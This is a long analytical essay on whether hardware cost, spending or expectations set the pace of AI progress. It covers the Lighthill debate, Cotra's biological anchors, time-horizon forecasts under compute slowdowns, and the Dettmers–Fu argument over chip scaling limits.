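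But the same formula shows why he did not expect better hardware to solve the problem. If a programmer finds a rule that reduces the choices worth considering from ten to three, the original computer can look about 21 steps ahead, because 3²¹ is roughly 10¹⁰. Without the rule, looking that far ahead would require a machine a hundred billion times as fast. Such a rule is called a *heuristic*, and the argument over Lighthill's report was largely about whether researchers would find general heuristics that were good enough.

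Chess shows that "cancelling out" was too strong. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so the ten-million-fold increase in search that Moravec described lets a program that examines every line look four or five moves further ahead. Better methods of skipping useless lines can roughly double that. Even this small gain, combined with other improvements, was enough to take programs from beginner to world champion.

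McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that Lighthill had presented the combinatorial explosion as a recent disappointment, when AI researchers had known about it from the beginning. His larger objection was that Lighthill's categories left out AI's own subject, the study of information and problem solving independent of any application and of how brains do it. He also thought Lighthill had missed the difficulty of representing knowledge about the world in a program. Most AI researchers, he wrote, believed they needed more progress on representation before programs could acquire knowledge for themselves.

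McCarthy did not blame slow computers. He thought chess programs would need to recognise patterns of play, as masters do, and that searching more moves would not be enough. He bet £250 that the programs would be better than experienced amateurs by 1978, and lost. He conceded that AI had been "only moderately successful" and criticised colleagues who programmed a computer to do something new without explaining how the program worked. His reply contains little evidence that disbelief was holding the field back. He thought the problem was difficult and that researchers had published careless predictions about it.

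### Three beliefs with different effects

"Low expectations" can mean several beliefs, and they hold back different things.

A funder who believes general intelligence is impossible has a reason to refuse any project that aims at it, but can still pay for speech recognition or industrial robots. There is little sign that this belief determined the conclusions of either report. ALPAC allowed that machine translation might arrive suddenly, though it thought this very unlikely. Lighthill came closer to the belief when he suggested that software might never reproduce the brain's ability to organise itself. He did not rely on philosophical arguments such as those of Dreyfus, whom he left out of his list of some fifty people whose views or writings had helped him.

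Funders who believe that neural networks are a dead end move money to other AI methods without cutting the total budget. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of their connections. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that simple networks could not do certain things. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, funding for neural networks then fell to "almost nothing". Minsky was one of the most optimistic people in AI, so the fall was not due to disbelief in machine intelligence. The belief that neural networks are a dead end probably held AI research back more than the other two beliefs did, since neural networks later became the basis of nearly all leading AI systems.

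McCarthy's belief that existing computers were fast enough has a third effect, which is that researchers who share it do not ask for larger machines. If compute was the obstacle, this confidence could slow the field as a budget cut would, by leaving researchers with less computing power.

### Spending and prices since 2012

The years since 2012 offer a better test, because expectations rose enormously and researchers have measured the compute used and its cost. Sevilla and Roldán of the research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024) that the compute used to train the largest models grew by a factor of four to five a year. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of hardware and energy for the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year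 since 2016.

The growth in compute is the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in compute per dollar. Taking 4.5 as the middle of the first estimate,

4.5 = 2.4 × 1.875.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so that each part has a share of the total:

ln 4.5 = ln 2.4 + ln 1.875
1.504 = 0.875 + 0.629

Higher spending therefore accounts for 58% of the growth (0.875 / 1.504), and everything else for 42%. Spending's share would be 63% if compute grew fourfold each year and 54% if it grew fivefold. "Everything else" includes cheaper chips, less precise arithmetic that runs faster, and better use of each chip. It also includes any mismatch between the two estimates, which cover somewhat different years and models.

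Over eight years at these rates, spending on the largest training run grows about 1,100-fold and compute per dollar about 150-fold. If budgets had stayed at their 2016 level, the same increase in compute would have taken about nineteen years instead of eight. This strongly supports the view that willingness to spend sets the pace. The comparison may understate the effect of spending, since large orders for AI chips encouraged manufacturers to improve them.

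Willingness to pay for chips does not require belief in general intelligence. A company that earns money from a chatbot can buy more chips because customers like the product. The clearest evidence of belief is what companies spent before the revenue came. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, and Cottier and colleagues put the hardware and energy for that model at about $40 million. OpenAI had no sales on ChatGPT's later scale to justify the decision, but it had seen what its earlier models could do and that each larger one was better. The 58% is best read as an upper limit on what belief contributed, because proven results and, later, revenue account for an unknown part of it.

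### Belief after performance

People who hold the hardware view can reply that AI started to work because suitable hardware had become cheap, and that expectations rose as a result. The history of graphics processors supports this argument. These chips do thousands of simple calculations at once, which video games need to draw a picture. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which suits the same design.

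In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, whose result convinced much of the field. They trained a network on 1.2 million labelled photographs for five to six days, using two gaming graphics cards. With five guesses per picture, it missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the competition's next-best entry. The cards cost about $500 each, so the experiment did not depend on a funding agency's opinion of machine intelligence. Google bought the three researchers' company the following year.

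In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its time, and not because it is better than the alternatives. The main methods behind the 2012 network were more than twenty years old, but they were painfully slow on ordinary processors, which work through instructions largely one after another. Hooker gives the example of a network that learned to recognise cats in 2012 with 16,000 processor cores. She writes that a year later researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

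Her argument is also compatible with the view that low expectations held AI research back. Gamers paid for the development of graphics processors, and AI researchers benefited by accident. If governments in the 1980s had believed in neural networks, they could have funded similar chips specifically for AI research.

A rough calculation suggests that disbelief in neural networks may well have delayed the field by about ten years. Grace estimated that computing became ten times cheaper about every four years. At that rate, the computing power of two $500 cards in 2012 would have cost about $1 million in 2000 and $1 billion in 1988. A group willing to wait two months could have used a tenth of the hardware, which would have cost $100,000 in 2000. An ordinary research grant could have covered that. Disbelief is a much weaker explanation for slow progress in the 1980s, when the same experiment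 would have cost $100 million. Even in 2000, a funder would also have had to pay people to collect and label 1.2 million photographs.

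## How the cost of compute could set the pace of AI

Moravec forecast the arrival of AI from the falling price of computing alone. Later forecasters in the same tradition also accounted for companies spending more on each training run and researchers finding methods that need less compute. The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2020 report on "biological anchors" by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

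### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, rather than AGI. Her model had four components: the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 methods, the rate at which better methods reduce that amount, the rate at which computing becomes cheaper, and the amount companies would spend. In the model, transformative AI becomes possible in the first year when somebody will pay for enough compute to train it.

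Nobody knew how much that was, so Cotra estimated it from biology in several ways. One estimate counted all the computation that animal brains have done over evolution. Others started from the computing speed of a human brain and assumed that the system would have to plan seconds, weeks or years ahead. According to Epoch AI, she spread 90% of her probability across these estimates and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that she put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

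### Yudkowsky's objection to brain comparisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected AGI sooner, rejected all such comparisons in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and brains use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people find comparisons of computation reasonable only because they know less about computation than about energy.

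In his account, the date of AGI depends on the compute available, how much people know about building AI, and how much compute an AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph only for available compute. He was also confident that a skilled enough builder could make a mind that uses fewer operations per second than the brain. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of slow operations in parallel. A chip can do a billion operations one after another, which for some tasks takes far less computation.

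In Yudkowsky's essay, which is written as a dialogue, an imaginary Moravec replies that evolution had no foresight and still produced general intelligence with about 10¹³ operations a second, so engineers with that much compute shouldn't find it very hard to do the same. Yudkowsky answers that, by that reasoning, supercomputers should already have matched the agility and vision of spiders.

### What has overtaken Cotra's assumptions

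Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes Cotra's late date mostly to a different number, her estimate of algorithmic progress. The essay draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's and Tom Davidson's assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Davidson had updated Cotra's model in 2023 to account for AI speeding up AI research, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. The figure of 2.8 in the table follows from the two below it.

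| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson assumed | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Gain from better methods | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match the network that Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained in 2012 fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress on general ability, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark. She wrote that she had spent less time on this component than on any other. Astral Codex Ten argues that the benchmark instead understated progress, because it had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while methods at the frontier were improving faster.

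A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The essay describes the distance to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². If effective compute grows by a constant factor every year, the time needed is

years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth).

Growth of 3.6 times a year gives a wait of 21.6 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year gives 11.7 years. Counting from 2020, the faster growth moves the date from about 2042 to about 2032. Crox's fuller recalculation of Davidson's model gives 2030, and Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from compute-based models now generally fall in the 2030s.

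Fast growth also makes the anchors matter less. At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, a 1,000-fold error in the estimate of required compute moves the date by only about three years. Yudkowsky's objection is serious if the anchors are wrong by much more than that, or if AGI will come from a method so different that nobody can express its advantage as a saving in compute. He expected such a change of method, but according to Astral Codex Ten, none had happened by 2026. Nobody has built AGI yet, so the compute it requires is still unknown, and the anchors are not confirmed just because the corrected model gives a date close to current opinion.

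### A forecast that leaves out the brain

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, forecast AI progress without using biology. Their measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and his colleagues studied how this trend would change if laboratories could no longer increase their compute as fast.

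Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

- Y is the time horizon in minutes, at 50% success.
- C is the compute used to train the model, in FLOP.
- E is the compute used for experiments, in FLOP.
- A is the gain from better methods, so A × C is effective compute.
- F is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon.
- t is time in years, and dA/dt is how fast methods improve.
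- β is a positive number that measures how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better.
- λ is a positive number that measures how strongly extra experiments speed up the search.

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". METR (2025) defines effective compute in a way that a laboratory could in principle test. The growth in effective compute between an older model and a new one is the factor by which a team would have had to increase the older model's compute to match the new model with the old methods, given about three months to adapt those methods to the larger scale.

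To derive the main result, write g(X) for the growth rate of any quantity X. The time horizon depends only on the product of A and C, and the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts. So

g(Y) = γ × [g(A) + g(C)],

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same.

The next step is to replace g(A). Dividing the second equation by A gives

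g(A) ∝ E^λ / A^β.

Methods can improve at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, which means that λ × g(E) = β × g(A), or

g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E).

If methods improve faster than this rate, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top, which slows their improvement. The reverse happens if they improve more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of any gap between the actual rate and this one closes within months, because compute is growing so fast.

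Finally, suppose that laboratories always divide their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Then C, E and their sum all grow at the same rate, and

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(C + E).

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been constant. If it stays constant, the time horizon's growth rate will be proportional to that of research compute. The paper's estimates of γ (0.454) and λ/β (0.95) give a multiplier of about 0.89, so 10% more research compute lengthens the time horizon by about 9%.

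### From seven months to fourteen

Suppose the growth rate of research compute halves, and the growth rate of the time horizon halves with it. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows at a rate of ln 2 / 7 = 0.099 a month. At half that rate, 0.0495 a month, it would double every ln 2 / 0.0495 = 14 months.

A system that can do four-hour tasks today needs three doublings to reach 32-hour tasks and six to reach 256-hour tasks. These take 21 and 42 months at the old rate, and 42 and 84 months at the new rate. If compute growth slows only after 21 months, the system reaches 32-hour tasks on time and 256-hour tasks 21 months late. The slowdown therefore causes longer delays for longer tasks and for tasks that require higher reliability, because the system reaches both later.

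The second equation leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version that includes them, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. In that version, if the growth of compute halves and staff growth stays the same, the growth of the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The doubling time in the example would then be just under 13 months.

The model also assumes that there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems take over the search for better methods and progress accelerates without more chips. Anyone who expects this soon has no reason to accept the forecast past the point where the singularity starts.

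### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for models that share methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, each released together: Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The versions within each family differ mainly in size and compute. They measured Llama's time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated Qwen's from benchmark scores.

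They fitted one slope to all 30 data points but let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for these starting levels (R² = 0.906). The line flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its small and large models on the same text instead of using more text for the larger ones. In the models behind METR's trend, the amount of text probably grew more nearly in proportion to model size. Adjusting for this difference raised R² to 0.949.

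The authors consider the evidence limited because it comes from two families and the adjusted line may still curve. A curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. The comparison also does not test the second equation. It covers models that use the same methods, so it cannot show whether methods improve in proportion to the compute used for experiments.

The assumption of steady growth is also questionable. Astral Codex Ten points out that time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when developers started letting models use more compute while answering. Whitfill and his colleagues do not count compute used to run finished models, so their equations cannot explain the change.

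### One-month tasks in 2029 or 2033

For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, partly from its tax filings. They used the company's spending forecasts up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at the rate of the previous seven years. In the resulting forecast, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

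If the old trend continued, AI systems would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. Under OpenAI's plans, they would do so in 2033. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the trend suggests. The main forecast puts 50% reliability on one-week tasks only two years behind the trend, but that delay grows to seven years if each increase in compute achieves less than the one before.

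These dates come from one company's plans at one time. The scenario is meant primarily as an illustration, and an accompanying web tool converts any other spending path into time horizons. OpenAI has also changed how it uses its compute since then. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The forecast leaves out this use and assumes that the split between training and experiments stays the same.

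### Better methods as a substitute for chips

A laboratory that cannot afford more chips can look for methods that need fewer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train in 2022. If methods become three times as efficient each year, about 1,000 chips are enough in 2024. The same paper estimates that the compute a dollar buys grows only 1.3-fold a year. Together, these gains cut the cost of training a model of fixed ability 3.9-fold a year. Better methods account for about four-fifths of that fall on a logarithmic scale (ln 3 / ln 3.9 = 0.81).

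This is a problem for a hardware view based only on the price of chips. But the rate of three a year is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5 from their own model, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2026 estimate of 10 a year that covers every stage of development, including training after a model's initial training on text.

People who hold the hardware view can reply that researchers need compute to find better methods. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) argued that faster hardware speeds up the search for algorithms as well as improving the performance of existing programs. If so, hardware is responsible for part of the gain that forecasters credit to methods. The size of that part depends on how much compute the search requires.

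### How much compute an invention takes

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it.

Many of the 36 innovations took little compute. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight graphics processors, a 2,500th of the roughly 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 three years later. Nine of the innovations took negligible compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. He concludes that limits on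 compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The trend gives more support to the hardware view. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required grew 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. So the cost of the experiments behind such an innovation roughly doubled every year. This may mean that ideas that are cheap to test are running out, or only that researchers use whatever machines they have. If the trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3.

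Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and most later tests at full scale. These could account for most of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. Barnett notes, however, that researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. His count also gives every innovation equal weight, though half of the innovations could have produced much more or much less than half of the progress.

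### Methods that only pay off at scale

An invention can be cheap to make and still need a lot of compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that methods for the initial training of language models improved by about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the scale of the largest models. At those rates, five years of improvement amounts to about an eightfold gain for small models and a nearly hundredfold gain for large ones.

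Most forecasts, including the one by Whitfill and his colleagues, treat the gain from methods as a number that multiplies compute at any scale. In the simplest version,

capability = A × C.

With C fixed, better methods can then raise capability without limit. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case in which each method needs a certain amount of compute to work:

capability = min(A, C) × C,

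where min(A, C) is the smaller of the two numbers. Let C be 100. If researchers raise A from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If they raise A further to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000 until the laboratory gets more compute.

Gundlach's results lie somewhere between these two formulas, so they suggest that progress without more chips would slow more than the usual models predict, but they do not show that it would stop. Alternatively, researchers may have found methods suited to large models because laboratories were building larger ones every year. With compute fixed, the same people might find better methods for small models. Data from a period of rapidly growing compute cannot show whether they would.

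### Research without growing compute

AI systems that do research could weaken the link between compute and progress, since laboratories would no longer be short of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues worked out when this would lead to a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI capabilities grow faster and faster even if compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

A laboratory with a million capable AI researchers can still be short of compute or good data. If its AI systems propose a thousand experiments and its chips can run only a hundred, more proposals add little. The laboratory also needs compute to run the AI researchers themselves. Uneven progress can also limit the gains from AI research. If two stages of training each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a thousand, the total falls by only about half.

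The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI from better methods) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so the return is 1. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimate the gain from better methods at about 6.5 on that scale. The gain in research effort therefore has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive.

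Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and models had gained roughly 16 points since the company's first coding agent in early 2025. A 9% increase for each of those points compounds to about a factor of four. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.6, and at that value progress would gradually slow if the supply of both compute and researchers stopped growing.

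This supports the hardware view for now, but the calculation depends on weak data. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would lower the product further. They also think the return is rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the effect of the latest models. It is also unclear whether extra researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a shortage of experimental compute. The one attempt they cite to measure this was inconclusive.

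### What AI researchers think progress depended on

In its 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts asked researchers to estimate how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if only half as much of one input had been available. The inputs were researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms.

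Survey respondents thought that AI progress would have been reduced most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and least if researcher effort or algorithmic progress had been halved. But their estimates for the different factors were fairly close, and the researchers who ran the survey conclude that this is evidence against the common belief that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. They also suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because unusually many answered that none or all of the progress would have been lost.

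*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an older survey, asked about the opposite case, in which compute is unlimited. 51.2% of participants said this would increase the rate of progress in AI research by 100% or more. Almost half therefore expected the pace to less than double, so they must have thought that something other than compute would soon hold the field back.

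## Whether computing hardware can keep growing and getting cheaper

If compute sets the pace of AI, progress will slow only when the growth of compute slows. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, investment in computing hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of methods about threefold. Multiplying these rates gives growth in effective compute of about 11-fold a year. The table shows how long a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute would take if some of these trends stopped and the others continued.

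| What continues | Yearly growth of effective compute | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends | 11.25× | 2.9 |
| Investment and methods, but chips stop getting cheaper | 7.5× | 3.4 |
| Cheaper chips and methods, but investment stays flat | 4.5× | 4.6 |
| Methods only | 3× | 6.3 |

On these figures, AI would arrive later if budgets stopped growing than if chips stopped getting cheaper. The estimate in the last row is probably too optimistic, because researchers also need compute to find better methods.

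### Why moving data limits a chip

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is known for methods of running language models in less memory. His *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) argues that graphics processors reached their best performance for the price around 2018, and that AI had "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". He defines AGI to include physical work, so part of his case is about the cost of collecting data for robots, but his argument about chips applies equally to mental work.

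A processor can multiply two numbers only after both have reached its arithmetic units. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for the multiplication, but the numbers still have to travel from memory. Dettmers writes that the resources needed for this movement grow with the square of the distance. One reason is that a wire's resistance and the charge needed to change its voltage both increase with its length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the delay. Designers can put amplifiers along a long wire, which makes the delay grow more nearly in proportion to length but takes extra energy and space.

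A chip's memory can't all be close to its arithmetic units, because it takes up room. On a flat chip, a hundred times as much memory covers a hundred times the area, so its far edge is about ten times as far away. Processors therefore have a small, fast store next to the arithmetic units and larger, slower ones further out, even though all use the same technology. According to Dettmers, memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. He says a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, but its memory could not supply data fast enough.

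A simple formula gives the speed that a chip actually reaches:

speed = min(P, k × B)

Suppose a chip has a peak speed of P operations per second, its memory delivers B bytes per second, and it performs k operations on each byte it fetches. The chip reaches its peak speed only if k is at least P/B. If P is 10¹⁵ and B is 3 × 10¹², k must be at least about 333.

When a language model answers one user, the chip fetches each of the model's stored numbers once for every word or part of a word it produces, and uses each number for one multiplication and one addition. If each number takes up two bytes, k is 1 and the chip runs at 0.3% of its peak speed. A chip with twice the peak speed would be no faster. If the chip serves 100 users at once, it can use each number 100 times per fetch, which raises k to 100 and the speed to 30% of the peak. The real gain is smaller because the chip must also fetch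 separate data for each conversation.

### Whether graphics processors peaked in 2018

Dettmers accepts that newer chips do more AI work, but he attributes the gains since 2018 to features that manufacturers can add only once, such as circuits specialised for multiplying tables of numbers, memory with higher bandwidth, and less precise arithmetic. Each step from 16-bit to 8-bit to 4-bit numbers halves the data to be moved. Two more halvings would leave each number with a single bit, the minimum. He concluded from his own research on precision that any further change would trade speed against memory. He also expects that improvements in how whole racks of chips work together will run out in 2026 or 2027.

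Price data do not show that compute per dollar peaked in 2018. If it has grown 1.3-fold a year, as recent estimates for AI chips suggest, it grew about eightfold between 2018 and 2026. This can still be consistent with Dettmers's account if the one-time features produced most of the growth. The disagreement is about whether engineers will find more such features, which the past trend cannot show.

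The weakest step in his argument is the inference that scaling will stop because chips no longer improve. He argues that steady progress in AI requires exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to supply much of that growth, so costs rose only moderately, but without them costs must grow exponentially. Yet a company can still buy more chips of the same kind. How long it can do so depends on money, electricity and factories rather than on the physics of a single chip.

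His conclusion that AGI will never happen sounds like the impossibility view, but he bases it on the cost of hardware. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* describes other people who believe that AGI will never come because it would take an extraordinary amount of computing.

### The limits that did not arrive by 2023

Dettmers had already predicted such a limit in *The Brain vs Deep Learning* (2015), where he estimated that the brain performs at least 10²¹ operations a second and thought a technological singularity unlikely this century. He counted an operation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch of the same neuron, although most of these pairs are too far apart to need a separate calculation. Carlsmith considers a figure this high unlikely.

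In an online comment written no later than 2021, Dettmers went further and called AGI physically impossible with classical computers. He wrote that the physical limits on chips would "be hit within a couple of years" and that models would not improve much after that. He thought a further hundredfold gain in capability was realistic but anything beyond that was wishful thinking.

Models kept improving after the couple of years ended around 2023, and the largest training runs kept growing as fast as before. At METR's rate of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon for software tasks grew about 380-fold between the start of 2021 and the end of 2025. Dettmers had not said how he would measure capability, so this figure cannot be compared directly with his hundredfold, but his forecast that models would barely improve was wrong.

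This failure casts more doubt on his dates than on his physics. Moving data was already a bottleneck in 2021, but engineers found ways to move less of it and connect more chips. In 2025 he forecast that these methods were nearly exhausted. That forecast allows scaling to continue until the end of 2027, so it has not yet failed.

### Fu's reply: most of the capacity is idle

Dan Fu, a vice-president at the AI company Together AI, replied within a week that current chips have a lot of unused capacity. According to Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), a summary of his essay, leading training runs often reach only about 20% of their chips' peak speed. The figure is often below 10% for inference, or running a finished model.

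If a laboratory raises its utilization, it gets more compute from the chips it already has. The gain is the new utilization divided by the old one. The table compares possible gains in training with the fourfold yearly growth of the largest training runs and the 1.3-fold yearly fall in chip prices.

| Utilization in training | Gain in compute | Equivalent growth of training runs | Equivalent fall in chip prices |
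|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 2× | 6 months | 2.6 years |
| 20% to 60% | 3× | 10 months | 4.2 years |
| 20% to 100% | 5× | 14 months | 6.1 years |

No real program reaches 100% utilization. The possible gain is larger in inference, where going from 5% to 50% would make each chip ten times as productive. If chips stopped improving tomorrow, better software could make up for several years of missing price cuts, but only once. A laboratory that went from 20% to 60% over three years would gain 44% a year, and afterwards could gain at most another two-thirds.

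Dettmers's account also predicts low utilization, since arithmetic units stand idle when memory can't supply them. Fu's percentages therefore don't show how much of the idle capacity software can recover. FlashAttention, which Fu worked on, gives some reason for optimism. It calculates one step of a transformer in small blocks that stay close to the arithmetic units, so the same chip uses slower memory less often and finishes the calculation faster.

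Some of the waste is deliberate. In *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, Trask describes a company that can train a model in three months for $100 million or in eight months for $10 million. It may sensibly pay the extra $90 million, because the best model attracts customers, investors and staff. If chips became scarce, such a company would have a strong reason to economise, so a shortage would reduce progress by less than it reduced the supply of chips.

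Fu also argues that today's models lag behind current hardware, because developers trained them on older machines. Clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had contributed little to the models available in December 2025. Judging by two of the largest American sites, it takes roughly nine months to build the buildings, substations and cooling, and two or three more to install the computers. Training then takes several months. A data centre begun today would therefore affect the models available about a year and a half from now, and a slowdown in construction would take just as long to show up in the models.

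Dettmers and Fu disagree less about what AI can already do. In *The End of GPU Scaling*, a 2026 episode of The MAD Podcast, both said that AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, were useful if people managed them well. Fu said agents could already help with the specialised code that runs on graphics processors. In a January 2026 post on automating his own work, Dettmers wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. But he also spent over 100 hours on an agent for his email and found that ordinary Gmail was faster.

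### Money and electricity

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Not all of this is for AI, but data centres are the main reason for the increase. At the same growth rate, the four companies would spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027 and over $7 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of what the American economy produces in a year. The growth rate will almost certainly fall before then, unless AI itself enlarges the economy enormously.

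Compute growth could slow without any cut in spending. If spending rose by 20% a year after 2027, compute would grow much more slowly than it has since 2012.

Dettmers considers the current construction of data centres reasonable because AI use is growing, but he thinks they could easily lose their value. If new methods improve models more than scale does, expensive data centres become a liability. He points to the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which came close to the best models with far fewer resources. Better software for running freely available models, or a shift to other makers' chips, could also reduce what the large companies earn from their hardware. If investors feared this, they might stop paying for expansion well before it reached any physical limit.

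Electricity sets a separate limit. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the largest operational site, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. If compute at the largest site grows fourfold a year and the work chips do per unit of energy grows 1.5-fold a year, the site's power demand grows by a factor of 4 / 1.5, or about 2.7, each year. It would reach about 50 gigawatts in 2030, roughly a tenth of average American electricity consumption. Companies could spread a training run over several sites or train for longer, but they would still need the energy.

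Memory makers can also limit expansion. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory mounted beside it, so a shortage of that memory limits the number of usable chips even if processor factories have spare capacity. Dettmers names better high-bandwidth memory and cheaper ways of packaging several small chips together as the only chip improvements still to come. He does not think even a superintelligent machine would speed up the memory's development and manufacture.

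Genewein and colleagues think AI could keep growing without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would give about 1,000 times today's effective compute. They consider it equally possible that current methods will reach their natural limits by then. On the hardware view, progress is therefore most likely to slow around 2030, if AGI has not arrived by then.

### Cheaper old abilities and more expensive new ones

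Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of matching last year's AI performance has been falling rapidly, while the cost of getting the best performance available has been rising.

They combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, that each model needed to complete a benchmark. Multiplying the two gives the cost of the whole test. This matters because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning, so each token can be cheaper while the finished answer costs more. For models that offered the best performance at their price, the researchers then fitted the equation

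ln(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × t,

where t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient c measures how the cost changes when the score stays the same. On a test of difficult science questions, c was about −1.67, so the same score became e^1.67 = 5.3 times cheaper each year.

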